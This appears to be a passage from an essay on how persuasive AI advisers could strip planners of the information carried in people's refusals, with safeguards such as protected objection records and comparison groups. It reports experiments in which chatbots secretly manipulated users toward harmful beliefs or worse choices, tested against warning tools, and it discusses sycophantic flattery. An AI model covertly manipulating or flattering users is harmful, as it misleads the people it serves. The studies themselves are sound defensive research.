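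People who have changed their minds also become evidence for the next person. The adviser can truthfully tell the cleaner that 970 of 1,000 households have agreed. Even a sound scheme would normally have met about 100 refusals, so if she assumes, like the planner who forgot about the adviser, that they all decided for themselves, she'll think the move must be a good one. But the adviser may have talked 270 of those households out of refusing a flawed scheme.

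Persuasion could also remove private objections, which preference falsification only hides. An East German who pretended to support the regime still knew what was wrong with it and could say so when it became safer. Someone who has sincerely changed her mind no longer has an objection to reveal. The effects of AI persuasion often fade, however, so the cleaner's doubts may return after a few months. By then she might believe that everyone else is content and keep her doubts to herself.

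Cascades can also be mistaken. Ellis and Fender (2011), in *Information Cascades and Revolutionary Regime Transitions*, combine Lohmann's model with an economic theory of democratization and find that a cascade may involve errors that leave everyone worse off. A false rumour about conscription could spread through a village this way, and an adviser that answered it truthfully, household by household, would help the village.

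### Credit scores and invisible feedback

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade argue that algorithms replace visible feedback loops with invisible ones. They start from Scott's account of high modernism, in which bureaucracies sorted people into broad categories. People who knew their category could accept it, dispute it or subvert it, and officials sometimes changed the categories in response. Machine-learning systems also adjust their categories to people's behaviour, but people often don't know which category they're in, or that their behaviour is changing it. Farrell and Fourcade support their argument with the case of lenders in the United States, whose new way of judging borrowers made it harder for people to see what they had in common.

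Until the 1970s, American lenders openly used sex, race and marital status to decide who deserved credit. Many also practised redlining, denying loans in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods. Anyone could see the excluded areas on a map, and residents knew that their neighbours were in the same position. After the law forbade such discrimination, lenders turned to scores that estimated each individual's risk. The scores avoided blatant discrimination, but racial disparities persisted and were harder to see, and decisions became harder to contest or organize against. Later systems used even more obscure signals, such as how much charge people's phones usually had.

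A credit score doesn't persuade anyone to drop an objection, so this case supports only part of the argument about AI. It shows that people can lose the ability to recognise a shared grievance even when nobody sets out to hide it. The housing adviser could have a similar effect. If each of the 40 households with early shifts mentions the bus only to the adviser, and the adviser gives each a different reason to move, each may think it is the only one with the problem.

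Farrell and Fourcade say that high-modernist governments often ignored the public's complaints, and that under authoritarian ones anything beyond passive resistance risked brutal punishment. The loss of visible feedback they describe therefore matters less in places where officials weren't listening anyway.

In *High-Tech Modernism*, a published reply, Janeway (2023) observes that the argument he is answering seems to fit the capitalist West, and that an analysis of China or Russia would probably look quite different. He also asks whether society might be mobilizing against the new systems. Critics had challenged the use of algorithms in parole and sentencing, and labour organizers were trying to enlist gig workers, whose jobs depend on algorithms. Janeway hopes for this mobilization more than he predicts it, but the examples suggest that people can sometimes discover what an algorithm is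 doing to them and organize against it.

### Confiding in the planner's assistant

A hidden transcript depends on people being able to talk where the powerful can't hear them. A tenant who now tells her worries to an AI assistant every evening may also be telling the city.

People confide in these systems. After withdrawing its flattering update, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Companies also use what people type. Han and colleagues used a million examples from real conversations, each with up to ten earlier exchanges, to teach their scoring model which messages earn hearts. *CharacterFlywheel* describes privacy rules that remove identifying details before anyone uses conversations for training. A city could do the same, and its officials might learn that many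 tenants were worried about the bus without learning who they were.

So a planner could, in principle, find out why people object, which he could rarely learn from everyday resistance. He might still not act on their reasons.

East Germany's rulers knew a great deal about private discontent. By 1989 the secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers, and it reported regularly on what people were grumbling about. The leadership used much of this information to control individuals and changed little in response to the complaints. Through the marches Lohmann studied, ordinary citizens learned about each other's discontent, which their rulers had known about for years.

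An assistant run by the scheme's promoter could leave people in a similar position, where the promoter knows far more about their objections than they know about one another's. When poor villagers in Sedaka gossiped about the rich, they also found out who agreed with them. Someone who has spent an hour talking through her worries with a patient assistant may have less need to call her sister. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* quotes a ChatGPT user who wrote of its flattery, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

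Tenants who realised who was running the assistant might protect themselves by praising the scheme to it and complaining elsewhere, much as the villagers handed over damp rice as their tithe. The hidden transcript would then survive, but the planner's record would be full of false compliance. The planner might mistake this for the tenants' honest opinion, because they had seemed to be speaking in private.

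The cleaner probably won't be as careful if she thinks of the assistant as hers. She tells it about the bus, it reminds her how close she'll be to her sister, and she feels better. A night porter three floors down is having much the same conversation.

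## Whether other channels can replace refusal

The city could learn that the first bus comes too late by surveying its tenants, reading their letters or looking at the timetable, even if neither the cleaner nor the night porter refuses. If other channels reveal a scheme's errors as well as refusal does, the fifth premise is false, and a planner loses little when AI talks people out of refusing.

### Refusal compared with other channels

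People usually give something up when they refuse. A family that turns down a new flat gives up its central heating, and few families would do that for an objection they didn't really hold. People can also refuse without being asked, so they can object to problems the planner has overlooked, such as a lack of buses. Everyday resistance is fairly safe while it stays hidden. And a planner who needs people's work will find it harder to ignore them when they stop working than when they write a letter.

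| Channel | Does it cost the speaker something? | Is it safe? | Does it arise unasked? | Can the planner ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday resistance | Usually, in income, effort or risk | Fairly, while it stays hidden | Yes | Not easily, while he needs people's cooperation |
| Elections | Very little | Yes, if the ballot is secret | No | Not if he could lose office |
| Surveys | Very little | Yes, if they are anonymous | No | Yes |
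| Complaints | Some time, and often anonymity | Depends on who reads them | Yes | Usually |
| Measuring outcomes | Nothing, since nobody has to speak | Usually | No, someone must decide what to measure | Yes |

Elections can force a planner to act, but he learns little from them about what to change. In a city with 200,000 voters, a few dozen tenants with early shifts are unlikely to affect the result. Even if they did, the new mayor would have to guess why they voted as they did.

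Surveys are good for estimating how many people have a problem that the planner already suspects. If the questionnaire covers the kitchen, the rent and the school, the cleaner may truthfully report that she is satisfied with all three.

Measuring outcomes is often the best way to find out whether a scheme achieves its own aim. Officials in the Shire Valley could have built ridges on a few sandy plots and looked for gullies after one rainy season, without asking any farmer's opinion. But some results arrive too late, and a planner may measure the wrong thing. The city might count how many households have moved but not how many people lost their jobs because of the move. False reports, like those of the Great Leap Forward, can also make the figures unreliable.

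Measurement has another advantage over votes, survey answers and complaints, which all depend on what people believe. Persuading a farmer has no effect on whether his ridges collapse, so the collapse can still be measured. But if the adviser has persuaded the cleaner that the move is good for her, she probably won't mention the bus to a pollster or write to her councillor about it either. Votes, surveys and complaints therefore can't make up for the refusals that AI prevents, unless they reach people before the adviser does.

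The fifth premise is therefore weakest when a scheme fails at its own aim and someone measures the right outcome in time. It is more plausible when burdens are unfair, because unfairness is harder to measure, and when people don't accept the aim, because a planner can learn that only from them.

### Complaints in communist states

Communist governments had reason to look for other sources of information, because their citizens couldn't vote them out or safely protest. *Dictatorship and Information* (Dimitrov, 2023) discusses the dictator's dilemma, in which a ruler can't tell when to make concessions and when to use force because frightened people hide their opposition. East Germany's leaders, for example, had too little warning of the 1953 revolt, which spread to fourteen of the country's fifteen provinces.

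Dimitrov thinks that rulers can solve this problem by building institutions to collect information. *Dictatorship and Information* treats using secret police to collect it from unwilling people as the easy part. Only some regimes also got citizens to provide information voluntarily, which a government needs to deal with discontent before it becomes public.

Under communism, Bulgarians reported problems by writing complaints. In *What the Party Wanted to Know*, Dimitrov (2014) draws on about 2,000 files from the Bulgarian Communist Party's research centre. He argues that communist governments learned what people thought was going wrong mainly through complaints rather than elections. Leaders used complaints to find policies that officials were carrying out badly, track corruption and judge how far people trusted the regime.

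No single source of information was enough for Soviet leaders. *The Case of the Soviet Union During the Brezhnev Era* describes the three main channels they used. The KGB security service tracked dissent, opinion polls measured general satisfaction, and letters of complaint gave detailed information about how people wanted the state to distribute goods and benefits.

This is good evidence against the fifth premise, at least for information. An official learns much more from a letter about a leaking roof than from damp rice in a tithe delivery. But the writer usually has to give her name and address, so she needs to believe the official is more likely to fix the roof than to punish her.

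The information didn't always help rulers. In the summer of 1989, Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, knew about widespread unrest and a plot against him in the Politburo, but his colleagues still removed him that November. Dimitrov mainly asks whether well-informed regimes survive, rather than whether their policies improve. For example, a government may stay popular by repairing the roof of everyone who complains, without ever finding out why the roofs leak.

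Such complaints also don't show neighbours that they share a problem. Dimitrov stresses that the reports on public opinion in Eastern Europe went only to people inside the regime.

### Using AI to ask people why

Consultation can correct a scheme if officials are willing to listen. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give the example of kidney allocation for transplants in the United States. In the early 2000s, people objected that the system might treat the elderly unfairly and neglect medical urgency. Public consultations with patients, doctors and others produced a new method that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years.

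AI might make consultation much faster. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through discussion. It works in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
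2. One language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines these predicted rankings, much as in a ranked-choice election, to choose what to show the group.
4. Members rank and criticize the statements. The machine writes new versions using their criticisms, and the members rank those.

More than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers repeated the exercise with a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom, in three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that groups of four or five discussed nine public policy questions for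 about 15 minutes each.

These results show that AI can help people agree, but not that it can help a planner find his mistakes. One in ten of the city's households includes someone on an early shift. If the city put its tenants into random groups of five households, about 59 percent of the groups would include no such household. In the other groups, the cleaner could bring up the bus when she criticized the draft. Tessler and colleagues report that the machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight after processing people's criticisms, which might help her. But the machine is designed to find statements that people will endorse. Everyone in the group might endorse "the estate needs good transport links", and the city would still not know that somebody has to be at work by 5:30.

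*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes the critic Volpe's objection that building a system to maximize consensus may conflict with the kind of free discussion Habermas had in mind. A planner looking for errors has a simpler reason to be careful, because the most useful objection may come from one person. He should read the original opinions as well as the statement everybody accepted.

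AI can help him with that too. The University of Liverpool built a tool called PlanAI for the planners of Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire, using 15 years of local consultation responses. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), a British government blog post, reports that in a trial the tool summarized three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) explains that it summarized every submission separately and also produced an overall report. The separate summaries are more useful for finding errors, because the overall report could easily leave out a problem that only one person mentions.

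An AI interviewer can also ask follow-up questions. In late 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals about using AI at work. Many mentioned a stigma attached to it, which people may not tell their colleagues about. However, Anthropic sells the product they were discussing, so some may have been polite about it.

Open questions partly remove the main weakness of surveys. If an AI system asks the cleaner what worries her about the move, she can mention the bus even though nobody at the city has thought of it. AI may also help people who would otherwise say little. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, cites a study in which adding a language model to mixed discussion groups of Afghans increased the range of ideas women contributed. This could have helped the South Asian forestry groups that learned too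 little from their female members.

People still need time to take part. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators save work for organizers but not for participants, who have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes giving people AI representatives to deliberate for them. That would take less of the cleaner's time, but her representative could raise the bus problem only if it had information about her shift.

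### When objections are cheap to write

Making it easier to object has a drawback, because officials can take the effort of objecting, such as an evening spent writing to the council, as a sign that a person cares about the issue. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this effort also keeps the number of submissions low enough for officials to read. Campaigns could overwhelm officials even before AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent local offices so many requests for public records that staff in places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to leave election work to find documents. AI lets one person produce many submissions, each worded differently, with almost no effort.

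This is already happening to planning departments in England. Councils have told the Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* project that they are receiving more and more comments written by AI. Peters, writing in a local government magazine, reports that one AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a planning application in Manchester. Longwall, in *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, describes an application for new homes in the Midlands that drew more than 500 emails from one resident, all apparently written by AI. They included an error-filled 160-page "report" criticizing a 35-page transport statement.

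The resident's 500 emails are evidence of only one person's opposition. AI also makes objections from different people less informative. Suppose, as before, that 300 of 1,000 households would object to a flawed scheme and 100 to a sound one. If AI makes objecting so easy that half of the households that would have stayed silent also object in either case, the planner will receive 650 objections to a flawed scheme and 550 to a sound one. The likelihood ratio of one objection falls from 3 to about 1.2, so it now raises the chance of a flaw from 20 percent to only 23 percent. The planner could still use the total to tell whether the scheme was flawed if he knew how many extra objections to expect, but he probably doesn't.

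The content of a letter can still be useful. If one tenant writes that the first bus reaches the hospital at 6:10, an official can check this in a minute, whoever or whatever wrote it. Other claims take longer to check. Planning Portal's *Planning news 13 November 2025* (2025) notes reports that some AI-written objections cite court cases and appeal decisions that don't exist, and an official has to search for a case before concluding that it was made up.

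Cheap objections are also fairer in one respect. eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism* describes a British service called Objector that uses AI to write "policy-backed objections in minutes" for £45. Its founders say it levels the playing field, and they have a point, since the cleaner can't hire a planning lawyer as a developer can. If she writes badly or lacks confidence, AI may help her make a sound objection that the city would otherwise never have received.

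Officials could use AI to sort the letters, but any bias or error in the sorting would affect whose objections they read. They might also charge fees or require more complicated forms. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that this would favour people with more time and money, and prefer methods that don't depend on the number of letters. On some online platforms, for example, people vote on short statements, and the system looks for views that bring different groups together. Officials can also choose a panel of citizens at random, which a campaign can't flood because people don't nominate themselves.

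AI can write 500 letters of objection for one resident, but it can't make 500 households turn down new flats. Because letters now take less effort while everyday resistance is as hard as before, people's actions are becoming more informative relative to what they write. This gives the fifth premise some support, as does a planner's ability to ignore almost every substitute for refusal. Consultation may tell him more than refusal does, but it won't stop him if he intends to go ahead.

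### Keeping refusal informative

A planner who wants to use a persuasive AI adviser could still preserve much of the information in people's refusals. The simplest precaution is to record each objection before the adviser replies. For example, a tenant who is asked to move says in her own words what is wrong with the move, and the city stores her statement where the adviser can't change it. The city also records whether anyone answered her objection or changed the scheme because of it. If she signs but the record shows that neither happened, her objection still needs attention.

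The recording has to begin before the adviser first messages any tenant, including those whose objections the city has predicted. Even a sound scheme will probably draw more early objections than refusals, because mentioning a worry is easier than turning down a flat.

He should also have someone other than the persuader judge objections. A supplier paid for each signature has a reason to mark the bus problem as "resolved" when the cleaner stops mentioning it. An evaluator whose pay doesn't depend on signatures could check the timetable and report how many conversations the adviser needed.

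A third precaution is to let a refusal stand. Once a tenant has said no, the adviser would contact her again only if she asked it to or the scheme changed. Suppose an adviser wins over half of the remaining refusers each time it talks to them, whether or not they are right to refuse. In a village of 100 households, one conversation with each leaves about 15 refusals if the scheme is flawed and 5 if it is sound. A planner who acts on whichever is more likely given the number of refusals will miss about 10 percent of flawed schemes. After three conversations, about 4 refusals remain if the scheme is flawed and 1 if it is sound, and the planner will miss about 48 percent of flawed schemes.

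### Warning people during the conversation

Software could also help people keep their objections by warning them when an AI system is manipulating them. Two experiments in 2026 tested this.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask an AI system for advice on a topic such as managing money. The system was secretly trying to lead them toward a harmful belief. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the AI's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labeled each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could click to see the exact phrase and the hidden motive it might serve.

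Warnings reduced how far people moved toward the harmful belief by 78 percent, from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. People who were warned also trusted the AI's intentions less and rated its advice as more biased. But people's confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points with or without warnings. Even with warnings, people didn't push back in about 40 percent of their messages, and they challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5 percent.

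In DISARM, the manipulative AI planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan, which wouldn't be available in ordinary use. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two people labelling the same 100 replies agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. A housing adviser's supplier is unlikely to hand over these plans unless the law requires it.

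AI Watchdog relies on the conversation alone. It is an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate AI model detects flattery, bias toward a brand or one of three other manipulative patterns. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, kept it separate from the chatbot so that the chatbot wouldn't have to police itself. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes manipulated them. There were five groups of 30:

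- People with no watchdog followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations.
- Those who got a warning during the chat and could dismiss it followed 53.7 percent.
- Those who had to write a reply to each warning before continuing followed 63.0 percent.
- Two groups learned about manipulation before the chat and got no warnings during it. They followed about 60 percent.

Only the warnings that people could dismiss produced a statistically reliable reduction. In one task, the chatbot favoured a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than another nearby. Half of the people without a watchdog chose it, compared with 13 percent of those who could dismiss the warnings.

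None of the versions made people reliably better at recognizing manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative one, and the groups didn't differ reliably in how much manipulation they thought there had been. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed modest effects. The detector also made mistakes, disagreeing with the researchers' script on nearly 6 of the 28 replies each person saw, more often by flagging manipulation where they had planned none than by missing manipulation they had planned.

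Both tools reduced the influence of a manipulative AI, so they might help people keep sound objections. They might also protect mistaken ones, since a warning about flattery doesn't tell the cleaner whether she has read the timetable correctly. Neither tool was designed to detect honest replies that don't address the objection, so a true remark about the new kitchen might not trigger a warning. It might help more to show the cleaner her original objection after each reply and ask her whether the adviser has answered it.

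### A comparison group

The planner could also leave some households out of the persuasion by choosing 50 of the 1,000 at random and keeping the adviser away from them until they have decided. He should expect 15 refusals from this group if the scheme is flawed and 5 if it is sound.

When there are 11 or more refusals, a flaw is the more likely explanation. If he suspects a flaw only in those cases, he will miss about 8 percent of flawed schemes and wrongly suspect about 1 percent of sound ones. With a comparison group of 100, he would miss only about 1 percent of flawed schemes.

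He can also use the comparison group to estimate how much the adviser is affecting the count. Suppose 15 of the 50 households in the group refuse (30 percent), but only 28 of the other 950 do (about 3 percent). The adviser has then probably removed about nine in ten refusals among the 950. This comparison works even if the adviser keeps talking to households until refusals reach a target, because the adviser isn't allowed to talk to the comparison group.

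False rumours can reach the 50 households in the comparison group as easily as any others, and so can neighbours whom the adviser has already persuaded. The planner could reduce this by leaving out whole buildings or villages, but people who live together often refuse for the same reason, so he would need more households to learn as much. The count may also miss a problem that affects few people. If the city left out 50 of its 400 households, only about five of them would include someone with an early shift. Someone should therefore ask people why they refuse, as well as counting them.

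A more serious objection is that these households might miss real help. Some people refuse because of a mistake, and the adviser could have told them about the night bus. If the scheme is sound, about 5 of the 50 households will refuse, and an adviser that persuades 90 percent of refusers would have persuaded four or five of them. If the scheme is flawed, the same adviser would have talked 13 or 14 households into something that may harm them.

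The city can reduce the harm to the comparison group by giving everyone the same timetable and a telephone number for factual questions, and withholding only the persuasion. It can also keep the group's flats available and offer them the adviser later. A few weeks' delay may then do little harm. During a measles outbreak, the same delay could lead to a child's death, so officials should rely on clinical trials and safety monitoring instead. Medical researchers usually justify giving some patients no treatment by pointing to real uncertainty about whether the treatment works. Similarly, a comparison group is harder to justify, and less necessary, when a planner has strong evidence that his scheme is sound.

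### Protecting people who object

Recording objections could also endanger the people who make them. Everyday resisters are safe partly because nobody knows who they are, and a file of objections could be used as a list of opponents. In Huashui, officials first listed the protesters and their family ties, then sent relatives to persuade them. An AI system that interviewed every villager could give officials such a list, along with each person's worries.

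The city could have an independent body keep the record, remove the names and pass on only the reasons. This protects people with common complaints better than people with unusual ones. If only one tenant cleans the hospital, "a cleaner who starts at 5:30" identifies that tenant. The body could instead report that some tenants start work before the first bus arrives, which is all the city needs to know to change the timetable.

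Another possibility is a survey method called randomized response. In one version, each person tosses a coin in private. If it comes up heads, she says "I object" whatever she thinks, and if it comes up tails, she tells the truth. Nobody can tell whether a particular person objects, since the coin may have made her say so. If 300 of 1,000 households really object, about 650 will say they do, and if 100 really object, about 550 will. These are the same totals as in the example of letters that are easy to send, but here the planner knows how many extra objections to expect, so he can tell the two cases apart.

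The coin hides people's identities, but it also hides their reasons. In a comparison group of 50, the planner would expect about 32 objections if the scheme is flawed and 27 if it is sound, a difference too small to detect reliably. People also have to believe that nobody will punish them for saying "I object", even when the coin made them say it. Stalin's officials punished villages for failing to deliver grain they didn't have, and people living under such officials would have good reason not to trust the coin. They would be safer if nobody recorded their objections, although their government would then have to learn about its mistakes from the harvest.
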